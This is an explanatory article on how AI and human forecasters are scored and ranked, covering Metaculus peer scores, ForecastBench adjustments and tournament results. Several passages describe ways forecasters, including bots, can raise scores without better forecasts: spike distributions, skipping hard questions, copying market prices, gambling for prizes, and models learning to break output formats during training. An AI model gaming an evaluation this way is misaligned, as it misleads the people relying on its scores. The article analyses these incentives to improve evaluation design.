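Differences in difficulty matter even more when forecasters answer different questions, since someone who picks easy ones will look skilled. One remedy is to subtract a measure of difficulty from each score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's, taking the crowd's forecast to be the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. This keeps the score proper, because the forecaster can't change the earlier forecasts.

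*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardizes the Brier scores on each question to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem because the spread of the scores depends on the outcome. Suppose the crowd's forecasts are all close to 10%. If the event doesn't happen, everyone's score is near 0.01 and the spread is tiny. If it happens, the spread is about nine times larger. Differences in Brier score therefore count about nine times as much after a "no" as after a "yes", and a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would get the best expected score by forecasting about 1%. Even if nobody exploits this, the method gives overconfident forecasters better scores than they deserve.

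As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains, ForecastBench's adjusted Brier score subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty, based on how all the methods did, and adds back the average difficulty. A score of 0.30 on a question with difficulty 0.25 becomes 0.20 if the average difficulty is 0.15. In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to an index, 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score)), so an average of 0.09 becomes 70. Taking the square root after averaging doesn't change the ranking.

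### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus's peer score uses the other forecasters as the measure of difficulty. If $n$ people forecast a question and $\ell_i$ is the log score of forecaster $i$, then

$$\text{peer}_i = \frac{100}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} (\ell_i - \ell_j).$$

The Metaculus peer score divides the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome by the geometric mean of the probabilities the other forecasters gave it, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by 100. On numeric questions, the published limits of ±408 imply that Metaculus also halves the result, as it does for the baseline score, since $50 \ln(35/0.01) = 408$.

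Suppose three people had answered the multiple-choice question about Ukraine's prime minister:

| Forecaster | Probability given to Svyrydenko | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | −0.51 | +104 |
| Ben | 30% | −1.20 | 0 |
| Carla | 15% | −1.90 | −104 |

Peer scores on a question sum to zero because each pair of forecasters appears twice in the total, once as $\ell_i - \ell_j$ and once as $\ell_j - \ell_i$. The median peer score on yes/no questions was +2 as of November 2023, so a minority of very bad forecasts must have pulled the average down to zero.

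The peer score is proper on a single question because a forecaster can't affect the others' log scores. It also makes scores on different sets of questions easier to compare. If every forecaster gave 10% to an event that happens, each has a log score of −2.30 but a peer score of 0, so someone who answers only hard questions isn't at a disadvantage.

The drawback is that the score depends on who else takes part. If Carla had given Svyrydenko 90%, Anna's peer score for the same forecast would have been +14 instead of +104. A peer score of +10 among weak bots may reflect less skill than a score of 0 among experts, and an unchanged model's peer score will fall as its rivals improve.

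The head-to-head score limits the comparison to two sides and the questions both answered. With $w_k$ as the weight of question $k$, on yes/no questions it is

$$\frac{100 \sum_k w_k \left(\ln p_k^A - \ln p_k^B\right)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

a weighted average of peer scores with only two forecasters. Each question's difficulty affects both sides and mostly cancels out. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* uses it to compare the median forecast of a team of bots with that of professional forecasters, and points out that testing the result is equivalent to a weighted paired t-test on the log scores. A score of 0 means equal accuracy. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus put 402 questions to the bots and 122 of them to the professionals, and the bots scored −8.9 on the 96 weighted questions that it compared. If these had all been yes/no questions, the bots would typically have given the outcome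 about 8.5% less probability than the professionals did. The equivalent figure for the spring 2026 score of −1.25 is about 1.2%.

### Questions that depend on the same event

A tournament might ask 40 unrelated questions and then 10 more about whether Tesla's deliveries will exceed various thresholds. If the scores on those 10 questions rise and fall together, a single event can decide the ranking. If every score has the same variance and the 10 are perfectly correlated, their total has 100 times the variance of one score, while the total for the 40 unrelated questions has 40 times. The Tesla questions would then account for 71% of the variance in the final result. Bosse and colleagues want outcomes to be as uncorrelated as possible because correlated questions reward luck and make real differences in skill harder to detect.

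*Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) proposes giving such questions less weight. With a weight of 0.1 each, the Tesla questions would contribute about 2% of the variance. More generally, if $n$ scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the weight that makes the average least noisy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

for each, compared with 1 for an independent question. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.12 each. In practice, organizers have to guess the correlation. Metaculus lowers the weight of questions it considers highly correlated, especially groups of related questions, and ranks forecasters by their weighted sum of peer scores. Williams and colleagues sort their tasks into clusters that share data or text, and give every cluster the same total weight. Asking one numeric question about deliveries instead of 10 threshold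 questions would avoid the problem altogether.

These weights have to be fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, or they distort the best report, as a divisor that depends on the answer does. Selecting questions can have a similar effect, because leaving a question out gives it a weight of zero. Lee and colleagues know the true probabilities in their simulated games and draw equal numbers of questions from each band of probability, but forecasters can't see those probabilities. Suppose a kind of event usually happens 20% of the time, and a forecaster who knows nothing else sensibly says 20%. If the organizer picks games so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that forecaster has an average excess Brier score of 0.173, while someone who always says 50% gets a better score of 0.083.

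Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered by reweighting their questions to match the original mixture. The models' average excess Brier score changed by only 0.002 and their ranking hardly changed, so the researchers kept equal weights elsewhere. Selecting questions by something the forecaster is told, such as how many turns ahead the question looks, doesn't cause this distortion.

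## How forecasters can raise a score without knowing more

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score on a single question when they report their true probabilities and the possible outcomes were fixed in advance. This guarantee can fail when forecasters are rewarded by rank, can skip questions, or can influence which outcomes count. Forecasters who choose their own answers can raise their score by naming an obviously wrong one, such as Napoleon, at 0%, or by giving vague or duplicate answers that a judge accepts. They can also exploit numeric scales, prizes and leaderboards to get a better result without making a better forecast.

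### Spikes on whole numbers

Suppose Metaculus asks how many rockets a company will launch this year, on a continuous scale from 0 to 20 with both bounds closed. The platform divides the scale into 200 cells, each 0.1 wide, but a launch count can fall in only 21 of them.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the company could submit a flat curve and get a baseline score of 0. If they instead put 1/21 of their probability into each of the 21 cells, the density there would be 200/21, or about 9.5, and the score would be $50 \ln 9.5 = +113$ whatever the answer was. (The minimum that Metaculus requires in the other cells takes off about half a point.) Knowing that rockets come in whole numbers therefore raises the score from 0 to about eight times the median score on continuous questions.

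Some bot makers in Metaculus's AI tournaments submitted forecasts with spikes, and Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution". When jkraybill asked whether spikes would get the highest score on a question with three possible answers, the reply was "Yes, that sounds correct."

If $m$ possible answers are spread over 200 cells, a forecaster who considers them all equally likely gains $50 \ln(200/m)$ points from spikes. A monthly count of aircraft deliveries from 0 to 150 has 151 possible answers, so the gain is only 14 points. An inflation rate between 0% and 10%, published to one decimal place, has 101 possible answers, so the gain is 34 points.

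A spike raises the score only if it is in exactly the right cell. In *Numeric forecasting has problems when bots forecast the same value for percentiles*, CodexVeritas reports a bug in Metaculus's software for bot makers. On a question with a range from 0 to 20, the answer was 12, but the code put a forecast's weight in the cell just below 12. Such a forecast scores −230 if it gives the answer's cell the minimum density.

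Bot makers have a good argument that spikes reflect what a forecaster really believes. A company can't launch 12.4 rockets, so a forecaster who draws a smooth curve gives most of their probability to impossible outcomes. The log score is meant to penalize this.

Metaculus objects that the advantage has nothing to do with skill and that people can't easily get it, because a bot submits its forecast as a list of numbers while a person has to shape a curve by clicking on a screen. The spikes can also earn more points than real knowledge. A forecaster who correctly narrowed the number of launches to between 10 and 14 and drew a flat curve over that range would score +80, 33 points less than the forecaster who knew nothing and used spikes.

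Both arguments are sound, because the fault is in the question. Metaculus fixes this by converting such questions to the discrete format, in which a flat forecast scores 0 however the forecaster enters it. This works only if someone notices that the answers are whole numbers.

Metaculus has also lowered the maximum probability a bot can put in one cell from 0.59 to 0.2, according to its announcement *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. The new limit matches the one for people on the website and cuts the highest possible baseline score with closed bounds from +239 to +184. It rules out jkraybill's plan of putting a third of the probability in each of three cells, but it doesn't prevent the spikes on the rocket question, which each need less than 5%.

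Spikes would make almost no difference under CRPS. The spiked forecast's cumulative probability rises in steps, but it never differs from the flat forecast's straight line by more than 5 percentage points. If all 21 counts are equally likely, the expected CRPS is 3.49 launches with spikes and 3.50 without. If the answer is 12, the spiked forecast does slightly worse, at 1.94 against 1.87.

### Forecasts that the platform rejects

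Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, partly to avoid extremely negative scores. The website doesn't let people submit such forecasts either. Metaculus acknowledges that bots therefore escape the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts.

Suppose a bot confuses thousands with millions and puts nearly all its probability above the upper bound, but the answer falls inside the range. If Metaculus accepted the forecast and raised its density to the minimum, the baseline score would be about −225. Because Metaculus rejects it, the bot has no forecast and gets a peer score of 0, the same as an average forecaster. Weaker models make this mistake more often, so rejection makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

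How unusable forecasts are scored matters even more in training. Log scores on yes/no questions are never positive, so if an unreadable reply scored 0, a model could learn to break the required format. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* prevents this with a fixed penalty, which is −8 under the log score and −1 under the Brier score. Probabilities are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst valid forecast has a log score of about −6.9. After training, at most 0.27% of any model's forecasts were unreadable.

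A tournament could similarly replace a rejected forecast with the nearest permitted one and score that. Forecasts missing because of a model provider's outage are harder to handle, since a penalty would measure the provider's reliability instead of the model's forecasting. Scoring them as flat forecasts would be a reasonable compromise.

### Prizes that reward risk

When a proper score determines a reward, honesty is still the best strategy only if the reward rises linearly with the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes soccer forecasting tournaments run by the mathematics department at the University of York. If only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster in second or third place near the end has a reason to stop reporting their true probabilities. They might think Brazil has a 55% chance of winning but report 100%, because they can only catch up by taking a risk.

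A forecaster who is leading has the opposite incentive, to take fewer risks. MacKay once led a forecasting contest with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers'. The person in second place had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along. MacKay's solution is to collect every forecast before the tournament starts.

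This stops people from reacting to the standings, but they can still gamble from the beginning. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five numeric questions and 30 ordinary forecasters, plus one who knew the true distribution behind every question. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting those distributions honestly, and 17.3% of the time when changing the width of two of them.

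In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, Sempere and Lawsen had some skilled forecasters take their forecast closest to 50% and change it at random to 0% or 100%. This group reached the top five more often than any other. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, behind a much less skilled group. The incentive to distort forecasts this way shrinks as the number of questions grows.

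**Squared scores.** Since March 2024, Metaculus has given each forecaster a share of the prize money in proportion to the square of their total peer score, and nothing if the total is negative. It calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. If a forecaster answers $n$ independent questions, with a mean peer score of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each, the expected square of the total is

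$$n^2\mu^2 + n\sigma^2.$$

The second term rewards variance. The winner of the spring 2026 tournament averaged 18.9 points on 288 questions, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. At those values, variance adds about 1% to the squared mean, but it would add 29% if there were only 10 questions.

A bot could gain a lot by gambling in a short tournament. Suppose it has 170 points after nine questions, and on the last one it estimates a 70% chance while all its rivals forecast 50%. If it forecasts 70%, it finishes with 204 points or 119, and the square of its final score averages about 33,300. If it forecasts 99.9%, it finishes with 239 points 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the square averages about 40,100, which is 20% more. At the end of a 288-question tournament, with 5,424 points already, the same gamble would lower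 the expected square by 5%.

So Metaculus's claim holds for a strong bot in a long tournament but is less convincing for a weak one. If a bot averaged 2 points instead of 18.9, variance would add 89% to the squared mean even over 288 questions. Metaculus also doesn't pay prizes below \$50, so a bot on track to earn \$45 gets nothing unless it takes a risk that pays off.

The claim also depends on the questions being independent. Metaculus runs two-week tournaments of about 60 questions, which it generates automatically from sources such as stock prices and Google search trends. With the winner's figures, variance would add 5% if the scores were independent, and 33% if each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.1.

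Metaculus's payout before March 2024 was much worse. It added up each forecaster's relative scores, $\log_2(p/m)$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome and $m$ is the median of the other forecasters' probabilities. It paid in proportion to the exponential of the total, multiplied by the share of the time the forecaster had a forecast in place.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so each question multiplied the payout by $(p/m)^{1.44}$, and adding more questions didn't weaken the incentive to gamble. For the forecaster who believes 70% when the crowd says 50%, an honest forecast multiplied the payout by 1.28 on average, while a forecast of 99.9% multiplied it by 1.90. (This assumes that the forecaster's own payout is a small part of the prize pool.)

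Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which forecasters with better scores get more tickets. If the number of tickets rises linearly with the score, and the total number is fixed, an honest forecast gives the best chance of winning. The organizer still has to choose how steeply the tickets increase. If the increase is too small, forecasters have little reason to work on their forecasts, but rewarding only large leads over the crowd again gives them a reason to report something other than what they believe.

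A forecaster can also gamble on a single event that affects many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 as of September 2024. An honest forecast averages over both possible election results, but the system has a better chance of topping the leaderboard if it assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

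In an extreme case, every question depends only on the election, and each candidate has a 50% chance. The honest system has a Brier score of 0.25. A system that gives one candidate a 100% chance scores 0 or 1, which is worse on average but better half the time. If ten rivals each do this with a candidate picked at random, the honest system finishes first only about once in a thousand tournaments.

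A model can benefit from such strategies without anyone intending it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* considers it unclear whether current models use them, since their forecasts aren't very consistent with one another. But if a benchmark compares many models with different biases, the top one is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The paper recommends testing on several separate periods with different starting dates. Over four elections, a system that commits to one candidate each time has only a one in 16 chance of beating the honest one, because it must guess all four correctly.

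### Choosing which questions to answer

A leaderboard that uses average scores rewards forecasters for skipping hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that somebody with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect a better average if they skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which would make the average worse. A forecast between 40% and 60% makes it worse whatever happens, because it scores above 0.16 either way.

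Subtracting the crowd's score removes only part of this incentive. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Saying 0% beats the crowd by 0.0025, so answering lowers the average of anyone who usually beats the crowd by more.

In Metaculus's ranking by total peer score, a skipped question counts as 0, so a bot gains by answering any question on which it expects to beat the others. In spring 2026, a bot that answered 51 of the 297 questions had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st. The drawback is that a good bot also falls behind if it enters late or has technical problems.

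Metaculus ranks models on its leaderboard with another method, which Lee and colleagues describe as a ridge regression on head-to-head peer scores. The regression gives each model one skill number, chosen so that the differences between these numbers match the results of direct comparisons as closely as possible. It also pulls every number towards zero, so a model can't reach the top with a few lucky answers. A model doesn't gain from choosing easy questions, but it can still raise its score by answering only on subjects it knows better than its rivals.

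The regression would also help against fake accounts. On a leaderboard that uses peer scores, a forecaster could create several accounts and have them make terrible forecasts on the same questions the forecaster answers. This raises the peer scores of everybody else who answered, so it helps the forecaster most on questions that few rivals attempted. The regression would give the fake accounts low skill estimates, so beating them would do little to raise the forecaster's own estimate.

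Sempere and Lawsen's simplest remedy is to require forecasters to answer every question. Alternatively, a platform could give each forecaster the crowd's median on any question they skip. A forecaster who sees that the crowd is wrong would then score worse by skipping the question than by answering it.

### Copying the crowd

Forecasters who know nothing about a question can get a good peer score by submitting the average of everyone else's forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31, while the average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. The result is the same if the event doesn't happen. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the scores, because the Brier score is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. The same is true of the log score with its sign reversed.

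Forecasters can raise their scores a lot by copying the crowd. The median forecast of the Metaculus community has an average peer score of 14.8 on the main site, and it has ranked in the top 10 over every two-year period since 2016. But copying it adds no information and makes the crowd slower to react to news, because the copies keep the crowd's forecast close to its old value.

Metaculus often hides the community forecast at the start of a tournament question. In some tournaments, forecasters earn half or all of the credit for having a forecast in place during this hidden period. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, each question was open for only an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

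Language models can copy a forecast without seeing the platform's own, because other sites may have published a probability for the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model could match the human crowd on ForecastBench just by looking up the market price. It mentions a question on the prediction market Manifold, where people had been betting since May 2023, and explaining their bets, on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

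The paper proposes giving every model the crowd's forecast from the start and measuring how much the model improves on it. A model that copied the crowd would then score 0. This seems better than trying to hide public information from a system with a search engine, but it only works for questions that a crowd has already forecast.

### The dispute over Metaculus points

In 2021, critics including the bloggers Zvi and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accused Metaculus of rewarding people for forecasting without thinking. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the argument. Everybody agreed that the platform's scoring rule, Metaculus points, was proper, but the critics objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast and how much effort to put in.

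On some questions, a forecaster was certain to gain points even if they were completely wrong. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could therefore collect more points than someone who spent an hour on one. But on a prediction market, people who trade at random tend to lose money.

Under the Metaculus formula, a forecaster could gain points whatever the answer by choosing a probability between 50% and the forecast of a very confident crowd. One part of the score compared the forecast with 50%, and another was a bet against the other forecasters. With 930 forecasters, these parts had weights of 120 and 150, and the bet was worth at most 2 before weighting. Suppose the crowd was almost certain of yes and a forecaster said 80%. If the answer was yes, they gained 81 points from the first part and lost some on the bet. If it was no, they lost 159 points from the first part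 but could gain up to 300 on the bet.

Metaculus's founder replied by explaining the rule in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (Aguirre, 2021). According to *Mantic Monday*, he argued that the platform deliberately gives a small reward for taking part because it becomes more useful as people make more forecasts. He also argued that a good forecast still earns many more points than a bad one, and that somebody who wanted to collect points without thinking would do best by repeating the existing forecast, which leaves it unchanged.

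*Mantic Monday* treats this as only partly reassuring. Repeated forecasts make the crowd look more certain than it is, and careful forecasters may lose interest if a dull strategy earns more points. The disagreement was about what the points were for, since a rule that attracts many forecasts doesn't necessarily rank people by skill.

In late 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with separate leaderboards for baseline and peer scores. The baseline leaderboard still rewards answering many questions, and forecasters can still raise their scores on it by copying the crowd's forecast once it is visible. The peer leaderboard is closer to what the critics wanted, because the scores on each question add up to zero.

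### Questions that resolve early

Many platforms average a forecaster's score over the time a question is open, which rewards people for forecasting early and updating often. Forecasters can game this average when a question can resolve early in only one way. For example, "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the year ends.

Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening, and if it does, the question resolves after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves no after 52 weeks. A forecaster says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the platform averages the Brier score only up to resolution, the expected score is

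$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2.$$

The first two weeks make up the whole average score if the event happens, but only a twenty-sixth of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting $p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/26)$, or about 74%, during those weeks.

Good Judgment Open scored forecasts this way in 2021. Sempere and Lawsen cite its question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand, where the crowd's early forecasts were too high. They don't think people did this deliberately, since forecasters can learn a bad habit from the scores they get. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government tournament where its team became known, but the other participants voted not to change the rule. The platform for its own professional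 forecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

The remedy is to average over the time the question was scheduled to stay open and count the days after resolution as 0. In the example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is 10%. Metaculus does this and illustrates it with Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast for the first week is 24%. The table shows the expected baseline scores:

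| Forecast in the first week | Averaged until resolution | Averaged until the scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (honest) | +36 | +56 |
| 99% | +68 | +48 |

This rewards honest forecasts, but it confuses people. If Alex is fired in the first week, somebody who said 99% gets only +2. The bot tournament avoids the problem by scoring only the forecast in place when a question closes.

Early resolution causes a different problem in backtests, where researchers ask a model about past events as if they were in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A researcher who uses it in 2025 already knows that the answer is no. A model that knows the date of the test can infer this without knowing that she died, because a yes couldn't have been confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned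 100.

The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

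## What benchmarks and tournaments show

Backtests can leak answers, so the most convincing evidence comes from forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus has compared AI bots with professional forecasters in six such tournaments since 2024. The results show how much question format and the scoring formula can affect whether bots or professionals look better.

### Bots against professionals

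The spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus asked 327 questions, annulled 30 and scored the other 297. Of the 173 bots, 111 came from outside developers.

Ten professionals answered 99 of the scored questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. Metaculus ranked the bots using only the questions that the professionals didn't get, and made the top ten a team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no and multiple-choice questions and the average curve for numeric ones. The head-to-head score is based on the difference between the two teams' log scores and is negative when the professionals did better.

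The tournament in the second quarter of 2025 had nearly the same design, with 93 shared questions. Metaculus broke down the results of both by question type:

| Question type | Shared questions, Q2 2025 | Bots' score, Q2 2025 | Shared questions, spring 2026 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 55 | −14.8 | 63 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | 17 | −32.9 | 9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 21 | +3.5 |
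| All | 93 | −20.0 | 99 | −1.25 |

There are too few questions to show that bots used to be worst at multiple choice or that they are now better than professionals at numeric questions. The published 95% interval for the whole spring tournament, −4.87 to 2.37, implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If scores varied this much on every question type, the 95% intervals would extend about 5 points either side of the mean for yes/no questions, 8 for numeric ones and 14 for multiple choice, and all three would include zero.

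Scores varied more in 2025, with a standard deviation of about 42 points, but the professionals' lead was still clear on each question type separately. The order of the types is less certain, because the 18-point gap between multiple choice and yes/no is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

The bot team gained 18.8 points between the two tournaments, and little of this gain came from the change in the mix of questions. If the bots had kept their 2025 score on each question type, they would have scored −18.7 on the spring mix instead of −20.0.

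Some of the gain may have come from better software. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus ran its own bots with a prompt that left out the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions, and three of these bots were in the ten-bot team. Many competitors also shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions. Such errors are less likely with a yes/no forecast, which is a single number. Scores on the other formats therefore partly measure how well a bot's software handles the format.

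Spikes on whole numbers may also account for part of the numeric result. The two teams shared 27 numeric questions in spring 2026, but the score of +3.5 covers only the 21 on a continuous scale. The other six must have averaged about +1 to give the overall average of −1.25. The bots' lead was therefore smaller on these six, which were probably in the discrete format, where spikes give no advantage. Six questions are too few to show why the lead was smaller. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, builds its numeric forecasts from percentiles and spikes, according to its developer.

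### Did the new formats hurt the bots?

The two tournaments in 2024 had only yes/no questions, and the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus report that the tournaments added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. The bots scored −17.7 that quarter and −20.0 the next.

The bots' score fell by 11.1 points between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus suggested that the new question formats caused the drop. Judging by the scores for each question type, the formats explain about half of it. On yes/no questions alone the score fell by 5.9 points, from −8.9 to −14.8, and including the other two formats lowered it by a further 5.2. The intervals are about 17 to 21 points wide, so much of either change could be luck.

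Metaculus also suggested that the professionals had improved by practicing as a team. The bots probably hadn't got worse, since those using newer models overtook a Metaculus bot that ran on GPT-4o throughout, with only small changes to its prompt and research. That bot finished 4th in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025.

### Other ways to read the same results

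Metaculus divides numeric peer scores by two to make them comparable with yes/no scores. Head-to-head scores follow the same formula, so this choice affects which format looks hardest. Without the division, the bots' numeric score for the second quarter of 2025 would have been −46.4 instead of −23.2, which would have made numeric the worst of the three formats. The bots typically gave the outcome 14% less probability than the professionals did on yes/no questions, 28% less on multiple choice questions, and 37% less probability density on numeric questions.

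Without the division, the overall score for spring 2026 would have been about −0.4 instead of −1.25, and the overall score for the second quarter of 2025 would have been about −25 instead of −20.

Counting wins favors the professionals much more clearly than averaging scores does. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, or about 63 of 99. If the two teams were equally matched, the professionals would win that many or more only about 0.5% of the time. But when Metaculus tested the scores themselves, it found no clear lead for the professionals (p = 0.247).

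Both results can be true because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. For example, if the professionals say 5% and the bots say 10% on events that each have a 7% chance, the professionals win 93% of the questions by about 5 points each, and the bots win the other 7% by about 69 points each. The bots then average about −0.2 points per question, so the teams are almost level. The average is the better guide because, unlike a count of wins, it comes from a proper scoring rule.

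The results also depend on whether individuals or teams compete. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot on the shared questions, but the professional and bot teams were nearly level. Averaging forecasts helped the bots, as the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Averaging probably helped the professionals less, because they could see each other's forecasts and so were more likely to make the same mistakes.

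Reasoning effort also affects scores. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with one shared prompt, mostly to compare language models. GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 at high reasoning effort, but scored only 4.6 at its standard setting. For all eight models that Metaculus tested at two levels of effort, the higher level scored better. The leading models were too close to separate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came second with 8.9, and its interval overlapped with GPT-5.1's.

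### The summer 2026 tournament

The gap stayed small in the following season, when the bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so two equal teams would differ by at least this much about 93.5% of the time by chance.

The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The 95% interval would run from about −6.6 to +6.0. Wilson found no clear change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

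Individual bots improved more visibly. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

A gap of about one point is hard to measure with a hundred questions. With the spring tournament's standard deviation, it would take about 800 shared questions for the 95% interval around a score of −1.25 to exclude zero, eight times as many as the ten professionals answered.

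### ForecastBench and superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

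The two projects measure different things, as Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) explains:

| | Metaculus bot tournaments | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Yes/no, numeric and multiple choice | Yes/no only |
| Questions | Written by Metaculus | Half from templates filled with time-series data, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms |
| Score | Difference in log scores on shared questions | Brier score adjusted for difficulty |
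| People | Ten professionals answering the same questions | Superforecasters who last took part in 2024 |

ForecastBench therefore can't show whether AI systems have reached parity on numbers, dates or names. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in fall 2026. These ask for points on a distribution instead of one probability.

Forecasters with equal Brier scores can also have different log scores, because the log score is more sensitive to errors about rare events. Suppose that superforecasters correctly give rare events a 1% chance and an AI system gives them 4%. The system's average Brier score would be only 0.0009 worse, which would be almost invisible on a leaderboard. On the Metaculus head-to-head scale, it would score −1.7 against the superforecasters, a larger gap than the one between the bots and the professionals in spring 2026.

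The statistical tests only weakly support parity with superforecasters. Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. Such values would be common if the systems were as good as superforecasters, but also if they were slightly worse.

The comparison is also less certain because the human forecasts are old. AI systems now answer questions that the superforecasters never saw, so comparing them relies on estimates of each question's difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026.

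Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecast on questions taken from markets. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like forecasting in some ways, because they often require judgment about one-off events, while the template questions reward looking up a lot of data.

But ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of judgment.

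*The Copier Line* also found that the published index isn't comparable across dates. The superforecasters' adjusted score had stayed the same since July 2024, but their index fell 4.7 points in four months because the anchor used for rescaling had risen 36.9%. Comparing an AI system's current index with an old superforecaster index would therefore underrate the AI system.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices must follow the market when it overreacts to news, and gives an example involving the US Federal Reserve in which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. One example is weak evidence, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work. Good Judgment also says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small.

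Good Judgment also says that Metaculus's professionals had led every comparison "by a large margin". This is true of the tournaments up to mid-2025, but not of the two in 2026. Its point that the tournaments cover only short-term questions still holds. The spring questions all resolved by May.

The difference in design also affected predictions of when AI would catch up. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended its trend line and predicted November 2026, so the July announcement came about four months earlier than that. Metaculus extended its own trend for bots that use a single prompt and got about June 2027. It attributes the gap partly to method, because its questions cover more formats and its bots read the news and combine five forecasts, while ForecastBench's simplest bots do neither.

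### One model trained with five scores

Tournaments compare forecasters that differ in many ways. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* varied only the training reward. It trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward. Every copy trained on the same 7,076 yes/no questions for the same number of steps. The test sampled five forecasts for each of 965 other questions, 28.5% of which resolved yes.

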